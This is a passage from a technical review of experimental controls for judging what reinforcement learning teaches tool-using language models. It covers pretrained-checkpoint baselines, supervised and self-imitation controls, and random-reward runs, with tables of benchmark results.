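| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 46.4 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 52.1 | 56.1 | 57.6 |

Text-only RL produced about 80% of the total improvement on both tests for the smaller model, and 41% and 72% for the larger one. The runs are not perfectly matched because the tool run also used a special method of branching rollouts and assigning credit. When Li, Xu and colleagues trained the smaller model with ToRL's recipe, its AIME 2024 score rose 19 points to 71.3% with hardly any tool use. The model never called the interpreter during its long reasoning, and made its few calls only while writing up the answer.

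Li, Xu and colleagues do not report scores for the starting checkpoints with an interpreter, but they do describe the tool run before its first update. Their procedure makes two attempts at each problem in text and six in which an inserted hint forces the model to write code. On 36% of the training problems, at least one code attempt succeeded and both text attempts failed. They take this as a sign that the untrained model could already reason with code. It could, but the figure does not show that code helped, because at least one of six attempts will often succeed when two others fail. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, with or without code, this would happen on 38% of problems.

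### Lin and Xu's proof

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools let language models solve problems they cannot solve in text alone. They define a model's empirical support as the set of solutions it produces with at least some small probability ε, and prove that adding a tool enlarges this set.

1. Take one language model and consider it with and without the tool.
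2. Any solution that the model can write without the tool, it can also write with the tool available, by not calling it.
3. Choose a problem whose solution must include m random bits that only the tool can look up.
4. With the tool, one call returns the bits. Without it, the model has to guess them, so the solution's probability is 2^−m times what it would be with the tool.
5. If m is large enough, the solution falls below ε without the tool and stays above it with the tool.

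Even 20 bits would make the solution a million times less likely in text. But the language model is the same throughout, and training plays no part in any step. The theorem is about S₁ and S₀, and it applies equally to a trained model and to an untrained one that can write a working tool call. Lin and Xu likewise write in a blog post about the paper that "tool access strictly expands the model's support."

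The second step also has a gap, because tool access can remove solutions from the empirical support as well as add them. A model that calls its tool half the time gives each text-only solution about half the probability it would otherwise have, which could push some of them below ε.

Lin and Xu contrast their result with the theorem that text-only RL cannot add solutions that had zero probability before training. If that theorem limits a text-only model to what its starting checkpoint could write, it also limits a tool-trained model to what its starting checkpoint could do with the same tool. The gain in their proof comes entirely from adding the tool.

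A second argument is that, under any realistic token limit, some methods are available only to a model that can run code. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while doing the same check in words would take millions. This is a good reason to expect a large tool effect, but it is again a comparison of a model with and without a tool, not before and after training.

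### What their experiments compare

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with RL on 10,000 mathematics problems, once with an interpreter and once with text only. They then sampled 256 rollouts per problem on two AIME tests and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 difficult competition problems.

| Test | Pass@1, text | Pass@1, tool | Pass@256, text | Pass@256, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
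| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The curves never cross, unlike those of most text-only models in Yue and colleagues' study. On AIME, the gaps at 256 rollouts are only two and three problems, but the result on Omni-MATH-512 is much stronger. With 256 attempts at each of its 512 problems, the tool model solved about 79 (15.4%) that the text model did not, and the text model solved about 9 (1.8%) that the tool model did not, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

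The paper is less clear about which text model it used in the pass@k comparison. It describes a text-only RL run and plots its accuracy during training, but the comparison labels the tool model "RL trained" and the text model just "Qwen3 8B". The scores suggest that the text model had no RL. Li, Xu and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-8B at 64.2% and 52.1% on the two AIME tests, within a point of the text scores above, while their own text-only RL run reached 66.1% and 56.1%. They sampled at a different temperature, so the match is not conclusive.

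If the text model was untrained, the comparison is between S₀ and T₁, and the 79 problems gained could come from the tool, the training or both. If it was trained with RL, the comparison is between T₀ and T₁, which at least removes the general effect of training. Either way, Lin and Xu did not test the untrained Qwen3-8B with an interpreter. That model might have solved most of the 79 problems, and testing it would require no further training.

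The same gap affects Lin and Xu's account of how the model uses code. They rated each Omni-MATH problem by how directly a standard algorithm would solve it, and found that the tool model led by about 9 points at 256 rollouts even on the least algorithmic problems. This is good evidence that the interpreter does more than arithmetic. They also describe three emergent patterns: turning an insight into a computation, exploring and verifying with code, and handing long calculations to the interpreter. All their examples come from trained models, so the examples don't show that the starting checkpoint lacked these patterns when given an interpreter.

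More tool use also doesn't necessarily improve results. In another experiment, Lin and Xu changed the training to favor earlier code. On AIME 2025, the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the first one moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, but accuracy did not measurably change.

### Bai and colleagues' four curves

Bai and colleagues did test an untrained model with an interpreter. They plotted pass@k for four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two levels of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems:

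- the starting checkpoint reasoning in text
- the starting checkpoint with an interpreter and a prompt that invited it to write code
- the tool-trained model reasoning in text
- the tool-trained model with the interpreter

The starting checkpoint with the interpreter had the highest pass@k of the four at large k. Adding the tool greatly increased the number of problems the untrained model could solve. Training with the tool then improved first attempts but reduced the number of problems solved at large k, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found in text-only training. This suggests that the larger capability boundary came from the interpreter, and that RL made the model more reliable within that boundary. The model had a fair chance to use the tool, because the prompt said an executor would run its code and the model already wrote code often in the earliest training steps.

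The same study suggests that part of ToRL's 14-point lead was available before training, because ToRL started from the same model. The interpreter substantially improved the starting checkpoint's average accuracy in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but not in geometry, and RL increased the gains further. Bai and colleagues did not have a text-only RL run, so they could not say how much of the further increase depended on training with the tool.

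Their curve for the tool-trained model reasoning in text is well below its curve with the interpreter. They attribute the drop to the model's reliance on running code. One would expect a drop from switching off the model's tool, and it provides little evidence about what text-only RL would have achieved.

Three months later, Deng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, presented the study again in a longer report with the two AIME tests. According to a footnote, they adapted it from the earlier paper. But they say they trained the model that reasons in text with "vanila RL" in a standard GRPO setting, without a tool. The curve is a text-only control if this description is right, but it measures dependence on the tool if the original description is right.

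The original description is more likely to be right for the original curves, because Bai and colleagues' explanation of the drop makes sense only for a tool-trained model. Deng and colleagues may have replaced that curve with one from a new run, but they don't mention doing so. Even then, the control would be imperfect, since Bai and colleagues trained their tool-using model with a different algorithm, REINFORCE++. This curve is therefore unsuitable for calculating an interaction. The finding about the starting checkpoint doesn't depend on it, and both papers report that RL-trained models lose their advantage as k grows.

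### A study with all four scores

Ma and colleagues report all the scores needed for the two-by-two design, including those from a separate RL run without the tool. The table shows average accuracy over six tests of fine visual detail.

| Model | Starting checkpoint, no tool | Starting checkpoint, tool | RL without the tool, no tool | RL with the tool, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 41.9% | 64.4% | 65.4% |
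| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 61.2% | 67.8% | 74.2% |

RL raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 23 points when the model trained and answered with the tool, and by 16 points when it did both without the tool. After training, the model with the tool was only 1 point ahead of the one without it. The gain from training was about 7 points larger with the tool (the interaction), mainly because the tool had made the untrained model 6 points worse. A paper that reported only the 23-point gain could easily overstate how well the model had learned to use its tool.

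For Qwen3-VL, the tool added about 8 points before training and 6 after, an interaction of about −2. The published 95% intervals for individual scores are 2 to 3 points either way. If the errors are independent, the interaction has a margin of about 5 points, so it is probably positive for Qwen2.5-VL and could be zero for Qwen3-VL. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which would widen the margin.

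A positive interaction can mean mainly that tool calls cause fewer errors, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL. Among questions that the model answered correctly without the tool, the share of tool calls that led to a wrong answer fell from 39.8% to 4.4%. Among questions that it got wrong without the tool, the share of calls that led to a correct answer rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, with overlapping intervals.

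Ma and colleagues also looked at questions from three of the tests. Qwen2.5-VL had failed these questions without the tool both before and after training, and still failed them with the tool after training. In 271 of 370 cases, the model never called the tool. Two of the researchers read 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. Training made tool calls much safer, but the model still often failed to call the tool when it needed to.

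## Supervised checkpoints as controls

A tool-use behavior that appears after RL may come from supervised examples, so a model trained by SFT is a natural control. But "the SFT baseline" can mean any of three models, and each tests a different claim.

| Control | What the model imitates | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-RL checkpoint | The examples used for SFT before this RL run | Did SFT teach the behavior before RL began? |
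| Expert imitation | Solutions by people or a stronger model to the problems used in RL | Would imitation have produced the behavior? |
| Self-imitation | The starting checkpoint's own correct rollouts | Is filtering existing behavior enough? |

If training included an SFT stage, the pre-RL checkpoint is the one the RL run started from, and testing it requires no further training. The other two controls, expert imitation and self-imitation, are separate training runs that start from the same checkpoint. If expert imitation also produces the behavior, RL was not necessary for it, though RL may still have produced it in the run being studied. Self-imitation most directly tests whether RL only reweighted existing behaviors, because the model learns only from rollouts it could already produce.

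### Finding out what SFT taught

Sometimes the way researchers built the SFT data settles whether RL created a behavior. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model with a calculator on Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They made the SFT examples by running a program that edited existing solutions. If the answer was correct, the program added a calculator call that confirmed it. If a step was wrong, the program corrected the value and inserted a calculator call there. The model was therefore trained on examples of checking before RL began. RL then raised pass@1 on 1,024 new puzzles from 35.8% to 66.0%, but pass@16 only from 73.7% to 76.6%. Xu and Wang's conclusion that RL encouraged more effective tool use fits these results, but it would be wrong to say that RL taught the model to confirm its answers.

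When the SFT data has no such explicit rule, the experimenter has to search the traces for the behavior. The search should use the same detection rule as the behavior counts. Someone should also read a sample of the traces that the rule did not flag, because an expert may check an answer in a form the rule misses. The experimenter then measures the behavior rate in the model before SFT, the SFT checkpoint and the RL-trained model, using the same problems and harness. The rates below are hypothetical.

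| Model before SFT | SFT traces | SFT checkpoint | After RL | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 35% | 60% | SFT taught the behavior, and RL made it more common |
| 30% | 0% | 28% | 60% | The model had the behavior before any of this training |
| 1% | 0% | 15% | 60% | SFT brought it out indirectly, perhaps by teaching the call format |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | The behavior may be new, if the zeros come from thousands of rollouts |

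The frequency of tool calls in the SFT traces can carry over into the model. In *CacheRL* (2026), the original SFT data averaged 8.1 tool calls per trace. Training only on 673 selected traces, which averaged 1.5 calls, reduced the model's tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. But the frequency in the data doesn't reliably predict the checkpoint's tool-calling rate, so the experimenter has to measure both.

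### One RL recipe with three outcomes

*PRIOR* shows how much the result of an RL run can depend on the SFT data. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image-zoom tool and a Python interpreter, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of three datasets of 2,000 traces. Each dataset had 1,500 traces that used a tool and the same 500 that did not. The datasets differed in the number of calls per tool-using trace. All three models then went through identical RL, with the same questions in the same order and an outcome reward.

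| Calls per tool-using SFT trace | Responses with tool use, after SFT | Responses with tool use, after RL | Change in accuracy from having tools, before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | −0.3 points | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | −14.7 points | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | −20.1 points | 66.2% |

A researcher using only the one-call data could have reported that RL encourages tool use, while one using only the data with four or more calls could have reported that RL teaches a model to avoid tools. Accuracy after RL would not have distinguished the two cases.

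*PRIOR* explains the pattern with a simplified model of RL on one question. Each small update multiplies the probability of every correct rollout by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If I is the share of rollouts that use a tool, C is the accuracy of those rollouts and D is the accuracy of the rest, then

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use therefore grows only if rollouts with a tool are right more often than rollouts without one. Before RL, the model trained on four or more calls was 20 points less accurate with tools than without them, so the equation predicts that its tool use will decline. The equation leaves out much of what GRPO does, including how questions share parameters, but it correctly predicts the direction of the two large changes.

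The number of calls may not be the underlying cause, because the datasets also differed in how much reasoning came before each call. This averaged 623 tokens in the one-call data and 161 in the data with four or more calls. In a follow-up, the experimenters cut the third dataset from 2,000 traces to 320, keeping the 240 tool-using traces with the most reasoning per call and 80 traces without tools. When they repeated both stages of training on the smaller dataset, accuracy after RL was 69.8%, up from 66.2%.

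The follow-up also had a language model judge whether the trained models correctly used the results of successful code runs on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark with images. With the original data, the rate of correct use was 64% after SFT and 58% after RL. With the selected traces, it was 72% after SFT and 84% after RL. The same RL recipe slightly lowered this rate in one model and raised it in the other, so a paper that credits such a gain to RL should also report the rate after SFT.

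### What expert imitation shows

Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) compared SFT with RL on the same data in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on each of three public datasets (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) that pair requests with reference tool calls, and on a mixture of all three. They trained each model on each set of data in three ways: with SFT, with RL using GRPO, and with SFT on half the examples followed by GRPO on the other half. A response counted as correct only if it reproduced every reference call.

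When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training examples, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in two, and the combination in one. When the training and test datasets differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings and SFT in 19, and GRPO's average lead was less than one point. However, 18 of the 54 settings used models trained on the mixture, which includes examples from the test dataset. In the remaining 36, GRPO was best outright in 25 and led SFT by an average of 1.4 points, based on the published scores.

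The average difference is small, but individual differences are large in both directions. On the xLAM test, GRPO beat SFT by 25 and 29 points for the two smallest models trained on Glaive, but trailed it by 34 points for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on ToolACE.

Some of these differences may reflect how often the models called a tool. In Glaive, 73% of examples require no call, while every xLAM example requires at least one. The smallest model scored 66.0% on xLAM before training, 45.5% after SFT on Glaive, and 70.9% after GRPO on Glaive. SFT may have taught the model to call tools too rarely, but exact-match accuracy scores a missing call the same as a call with a wrong argument.

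Laskar and colleagues show that imitation is usually enough, and often better than RL, for reproducing reference calls on familiar kinds of requests. Their accuracy scores don't show whether either method would teach a model to check an answer with code or to search again after a poor result. Their reward also gave partial credit for the right format, tool name and arguments, so it guided the model much more closely than an outcome reward would. GRPO also used substantially more computing time per example, and they did not adjust for this.

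To test a claim about behavior, an experimenter would train a model on full expert traces for the RL problems, then count how often it and the RL-trained model show the behavior on the same test. Zhai and colleagues' study of search agents includes a supervised run matched to its RL run. The experimenter would also need to count how often the experts show the behavior. If the expert traces never include a code check, for example, a model's failure to learn one by imitation is little evidence of what imitation can teach.

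### Training on the model's own successes

Self-imitation is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For a tool-using model, the control has five steps:

1. Sample the starting checkpoint on the RL training problems with the same tool, prompt, limits and temperature as in RL. The total number of rollouts should match the RL run's.
2. Keep the rollouts whose final answers are correct according to the RL run's checker, and do not select for tool use.
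3. Remove duplicates and limit the number of rollouts kept per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
4. Fine-tune the starting checkpoint on the rollouts that remain. Leave tool outputs out of the loss, but include the token that ends a response.
5. Measure accuracy and the behavior rate in the harness used for the RL-trained model.

Filtering alone can make a behavior more common. If a behavior occurs in a share b of rollouts, and rollouts succeed with probability s₁ when they include it and s₀ when they don't, its share among the correct rollouts is

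b · s₁ / (b · s₁ + (1 − b) · s₀)

Suppose the starting checkpoint checks its answers with code in 10% of rollouts, and that 60% of these rollouts are correct, compared with 30% of the others. Checks then appear in 18% of the correct rollouts, so a model that imitated the correct rollouts faithfully would check 18% of the time. If the RL-trained model checks 70% of the time, one round of filtering for correct rollouts cannot explain the result.

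But RL is more like many rounds of filtering, each on rollouts from the latest version of the model. If the success rates in the example stayed the same, each round would double the odds of a check, and five rounds would raise the rate from 10% to 78%. A fairer control repeats the five steps several times. If repeated self-imitation produces the behavior as often as RL does, reweighting is enough to explain the change. If it falls short, the behavior may still not be new, because RL also learns from failed rollouts and refreshes its samples much more often.

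Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran this control on a task without tools. Qwen3-4B-Base had to filter and transform a range of whole numbers according to written instructions and answer with one number. Chaudhry drew 19,200 rollouts for self-imitation, the same number that GRPO used, with 192 on each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for self-imitation but only one recipe for GRPO. On new problems, the starting checkpoint scored 67.3%, the self-imitation model 69.6%, and the GRPO model 78.8%.

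Repeating self-imitation helped somewhat. On the 73 problems that the starting checkpoint solved in some but not all of eight attempts, one round scored 66.9%, three rounds scored 70.1%, and GRPO scored 77.8%. The two extra rounds closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO, though rerunning the same test on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

Nothing indicates that GRPO taught the model to solve new problems, despite its lead. The starting checkpoint solved 98% of 100 test problems when given 64 attempts at each, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Most of GRPO's advantage came from solving hard problems more reliably. Self-imitation had little chance to learn these, because only 595 of its 7,961 training rollouts came from hard problems. Chaudhry did not limit the number of rollouts per problem and acknowledges that a limit might narrow the gap. Chaudhry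 also cites two studies in which filtered training that drew new samples from the current model at every iteration performed about as well as GRPO.

Several tool-use studies come close to this control but select rollouts for more than correctness. *InfoFlow* (2025) prepared a search agent for RL by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own correct rollouts. A stronger model first removed those with lucky answers or flawed reasoning, so the remaining rollouts, roughly 3,450, also reflected that model's judgment of good searching. *EvolveSearch* (2025) first required a high reward and then favored the rollouts with the most tool calls. An increase in tool use after such training would not show that selecting for correct answers was enough to cause it.

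*SAAS* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with *Search-R1* (2025), an RL method for search agents, on seven question-answering benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuned version answered 45.7% of questions correctly with 1.56 searches per question, and the RL version answered 42.9% with 1.25. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuned version answered 40.6% with 1.63 searches, and the RL version answered 41.2% with 1.47. If the fine-tuning data came from the untrained models' own rollouts, filtering was enough to match RL in accuracy and amount of searching. If a stronger model wrote the data, the comparison is between RL and imitating an expert. In either case, the average number of searches does not show how often an agent rewrites a failed query or checks one source against another.

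### A preview that needs no training

An experimenter can estimate the effect of one round of self-imitation before training anything, by comparing the behavior's rate in the starting checkpoint's correct rollouts with its rate in all the checkpoint's rollouts. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that make this possible. Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to do everyday tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, first by SFT on 892 traces from a stronger model and then by RL. Calls to the shell, a general-purpose command line, fell from 22.6% of all tool calls in 100 rollouts from the SFT checkpoint to 13.9% in 100 from the RL-trained model, while calls to tools made for particular services became more common. Yu and colleagues suggest that RL taught the model to choose the right specialized tool.

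In the SFT checkpoint's successful rollouts, however, shell calls already made up only 13.2% of tool calls. Filtering for success would therefore predict a change about as large as the one RL produced overall. RL may have reduced shell use further, since the share in the RL-trained model's successful rollouts was only 5.6%. But the two models may have succeeded on different tasks, and easier tasks may also need the shell less. Comparing the shares task by task would avoid this problem.

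One hundred rollouts is also a small sample for this measure, because calls in the same rollout are not independent. Suppose the SFT checkpoint's 100 rollouts contained 1,000 calls, 226 of them to the shell. If five rollouts had become stuck and made 20 shell calls each, leaving them out would reduce the shell's share from 22.6% to 14%, so five rollouts could account for the entire difference. Reporting the share of rollouts with at least one shell call would make the comparison less sensitive to a few stuck rollouts.

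Yu and colleagues also found that RL increased self-verification, which they defined as reading back from a service after changing something in it. They compared only the SFT and RL-trained models, so the behavior could have come from the stronger model's traces or from the model before SFT. Counting read-backs in the 892 traces and in rollouts from the model before SFT would help show which.

### What a "base" model has already seen

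Starting RL from a base model avoids a separate SFT stage, but the base model may have seen tool use during pretraining. Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a publicly released base model whose pretraining included a 7-billion-token corpus of tool-use rollouts and about 1 billion tokens of search traces. The training data also included rollouts from Yandex's own RL runs. The examples followed a chat format with separate roles for the model and the tools, and Yandex recommends keeping that format in later training. A researcher could start RL from this model and report that tool use emerged without demonstrations, although the model had already been trained on many, including some generated during RL.

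Yandex also tested how agentic pretraining data, meaning examples of multi-step tool use, affects RL. It took base models pretrained with and without this data, gave them the same SFT, and then trained them with RL. The model that had seen agentic data trained more stably and reached higher performance, though the report gives no figures. Two runs with identical SFT and RL can therefore end differently because of pretraining. The comparison concerns performance, so it doesn't identify which tool-use habits, if any, came from the pretraining data.

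Other researchers often cannot repeat this kind of test. Yandex, for example, released only the checkpoint from after a late pretraining stage for reasoning, which raised the share of AIME 2026 problems its model solved within 32 attempts from 33.3% to 96.7%. Without the earlier checkpoint, researchers can still search any published pretraining data for the behavior and sample the released model many times in its own tool format. Claims based on these checks should cover only what RL changed relative to the released checkpoint, because a "base" model may have learned the behavior from examples that only the company can inspect.

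## Training with random or format-only rewards

A behavior can become more common during RL for reasons other than the reward for correct answers. An experimenter can test for this by repeating the run with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the share of rollouts that check an answer with code still rises from 20% to 60%, the rise in the original run doesn't by itself show that rewarding correct answers taught the model to check.

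Researchers have used three rewards for this purpose:

- A random reward gives each rollout 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, whatever the rollout contains.
- A format-only reward gives 1 to any rollout that states its answer in the required form, such as inside a box. It can still teach a model to finish its responses.
- A wrong-label reward gives 1 to rollouts that reach a particular wrong answer. It can still favor careful work, because a plausible wrong answer often comes from mostly sound reasoning.

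Only the random reward carries no information about the rollout. *Checking the Checkers* measures how much a reward reveals about correctness as

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that don't. A perfect checker has J = 1. A random reward that pays with probability γ has ρ⁺ = γ and ρ⁻ = 1 − γ, so J = 0 for any γ, and the theory predicts no consistent learning.

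### Accuracy gains from uninformative rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of five rewards and kept the other settings the same. The starting checkpoint wrote code in 65% of its responses and scored 49.4% on MATH-500. That baseline is low, which probably inflates all the gains below.

| Reward | What earned it | Accuracy gain after 300 steps | Responses with code at step 150 |
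|---|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 points | 47% |
| Majority vote | The starting checkpoint's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 72% |
| Wrong label | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 86% |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 82% |
| Format-only | Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 93% |

The gains for the true and random rewards also appear in the paper's final version, and the other figures come from its first version.

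Nothing executed the model's code. In one response, the model wrote a short Python program to find the distance between two points, then wrote the output itself, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. This closely resembles tool use, but the model never received an error message or a result it hadn't predicted.

Code use rose to about 90% within 15 steps with every reward except the random one, with which it rose more gradually, eventually reaching 95.6%. With the true reward, code use later fell as the model got better at reasoning in text. A researcher could therefore have reported that RL taught the model to reason in code, or the opposite, depending on whether they stopped the true-reward run at step 15 or step 150. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by one of the paper's co-authors, suggests that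 much of RL's effect on these models is to help them use code reasoning more. That explanation fits the results with the random reward better than those with the true reward, which produced the highest accuracy with the least code.

More code helped this model at first. Before training, its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) Forcing each response to begin "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues changed the format-only reward to exclude responses with code, the gain disappeared. The wrong-label reward kept its MATH-500 gain after the same change, so code cannot explain all of the gains. Avoiding repetition also helped, and they could reward that directly too.

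### How clipping could favor common behavior

Shao and colleagues attribute the random reward's success to clipping, a rule that limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. The fact that most of the rewarded responses were correct does not alone explain it. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so if most of the randomly rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalized ones are too.

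1. The model generates a batch of rollouts and learns from it in several updates, eight in their setup. After the first update, a token's probability may differ from its probability when the model sampled it. Call the new probability divided by the old one the ratio.
2. Clipping ignores a positive advantage once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative one once the ratio drops below 0.8.
3. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average while the ratio stays between these limits.
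4. Above 1.2, only negative advantages still count, so on average they push the probability back down. Below 0.8, only positive advantages count, and they push it back up.
5. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible. If it drifts upward, clipping never pushes it back. A token that starts at 0.02 meets resistance as soon as it passes 0.024.
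6. Over many updates, probability therefore shifts toward tokens that were already common. If the model usually starts writing code, it starts writing code more often.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports part of this account by proving that, with random rewards, the upper clipping limit makes a model's outputs less varied and the lower one makes them more varied. The balance between the two limits could therefore change the result of a random-reward control.

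Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping. Without it, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Two of their three methods made only one update per batch, so the model received an eighth as many updates. The third method only switched clipping off, and some of those runs still reached high accuracy, depending on the random seed.

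### The challenge to the clipping explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got nearly the reverse result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

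That calculation doesn't rule out clipping, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Random pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the sum of constant pushes grows in proportion to that number. A constant push one-seventeenth as large would catch up after about 290 updates. The runs that improved under random rewards without clipping are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation.

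Chen, Li and colleagues think the model's strength matters more. With random rewards and no clipping, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much as the 7-billion-parameter model, and the larger model made little progress when trained on harder problems.

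Their theory explains only part of this pattern. In a group of G rollouts with n correct, replacing the true reward with a random one costs the correct rollouts an average total advantage (before GRPO rescales it) of

n(G − n) / G

With 16 rollouts, this loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are. In each case, it equals the entire advantage that the true reward would have given. The variance follows the same pattern, which helps explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less. The formula gives no reason to expect accuracy to rise, because random rewards don't favor correct rollouts over wrong ones on average.

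### Contamination as a rival explanation

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining and that any training helps it recall the answers. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since the gains from uninformative rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers. However, it classifies questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of the explanation being tested.

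Chen, Li and colleagues consider their Llama result evidence against contamination, but they acknowledge that the model's base and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Mirage or Method?*, using the Operation problems from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to require little outside knowledge. Neither of their models could complete any of these problems from partial text. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%, while the true reward raised them to 82.4% and 76.0%. A format-only reward improved Qwen by 10 points and Llama by 8, so part of the gain from random rewards may also come from format. Random rewards can therefore produce a gain without contamination, though contamination could still explain much of the gain on MATH-500.

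*Checking the Checkers*, which reviewed this work in October 2026, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Experimenters can use the control without settling that question, because a random reward cannot favor rollouts for being correct, and any rise it produces must have another cause.

### The same reward, different models

Wu, Wang and colleagues also counted how often their models reasoned in code. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that contained code.

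| | MATH-500 | Logic puzzles (SynLogic) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 89.1 | 57.3 |
| After RL with the true reward | 12.4 | 21.7 |
| With wrong labels | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| With a random reward | 94.2 | 48.2 |
| With a format-only reward | 96.7 | 50.7 |

The true reward nearly eliminated code on MATH-500, while the random and format-only rewards made it slightly more common. Rewarding correct answers probably favored text, because Shao and colleagues found that this general-purpose model answered 61.5% of problems correctly without code and 39.9% with it, the opposite of the mathematics model's pattern. Random rewards still raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 16.7 points. The five-point rise in code use can hardly explain that gain, since the model was less accurate when it wrote code.

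Wrong labels changed the model's code use in much the same way as correct ones, which is good evidence that they are an informative reward. An experimenter who used them as the control would have concluded that the decline in code use had little to do with the task reward.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote no code on KOR-Bench's Operation and Counterfactual problems before training. After training, its highest rate of code use was 0.8%, with the true reward. Because the model wasn't already writing code, random rewards had no such behavior to amplify, and its improvement on the Operation problems must have come from something other than increased code use.

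A random-reward result for one model cannot serve as the control for another. This is a practical problem because 44 of the 46 training studies in *Checking the Checkers* used a Qwen model. The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematics problems. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, the model barely improved on the MATH benchmark and got worse on AMC, another mathematics benchmark.

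### Running the control with a real tool

None of these studies ran the control with a tool that actually executed. The closest may be *Screenshots or Tools?*, which gave a training bonus for calling functions, but that bonus rewarded the behavior itself. *Checking the Checkers* notes that no training studies of verification for agents exist yet.

The results might differ with a real interpreter. A random reward does not favor successful calls over calls that return errors, so calls might become more frequent without becoming more useful. The control would then show which part of the change came from the task reward.

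For a tool-use task, the procedure would be:

1. Start from the same checkpoint as the original run, with the same problems, prompt, tool, limits, number of steps and clipping limits.
2. Score each rollout with the real checker, then shuffle the scores among the rollouts in its group. This keeps the number of rewards in each group the same but breaks their link to correctness. With coin flips, almost every group of 16 contains both rewards and penalties, so the model also learns from problems on which every rollout would really have failed.
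3. For a format-only run, reward the form of the final answer and nothing about tool calls. When Shao and colleagues rewarded any response that contained the word "python", code use passed 99% within 20 steps.
4. Repeat the run with several random seeds, because individual random-reward runs can drift in either direction.
5. Measure the behavior rate on the same test problems at the same steps as in the original run, along with accuracy and the share of calls that run without error.

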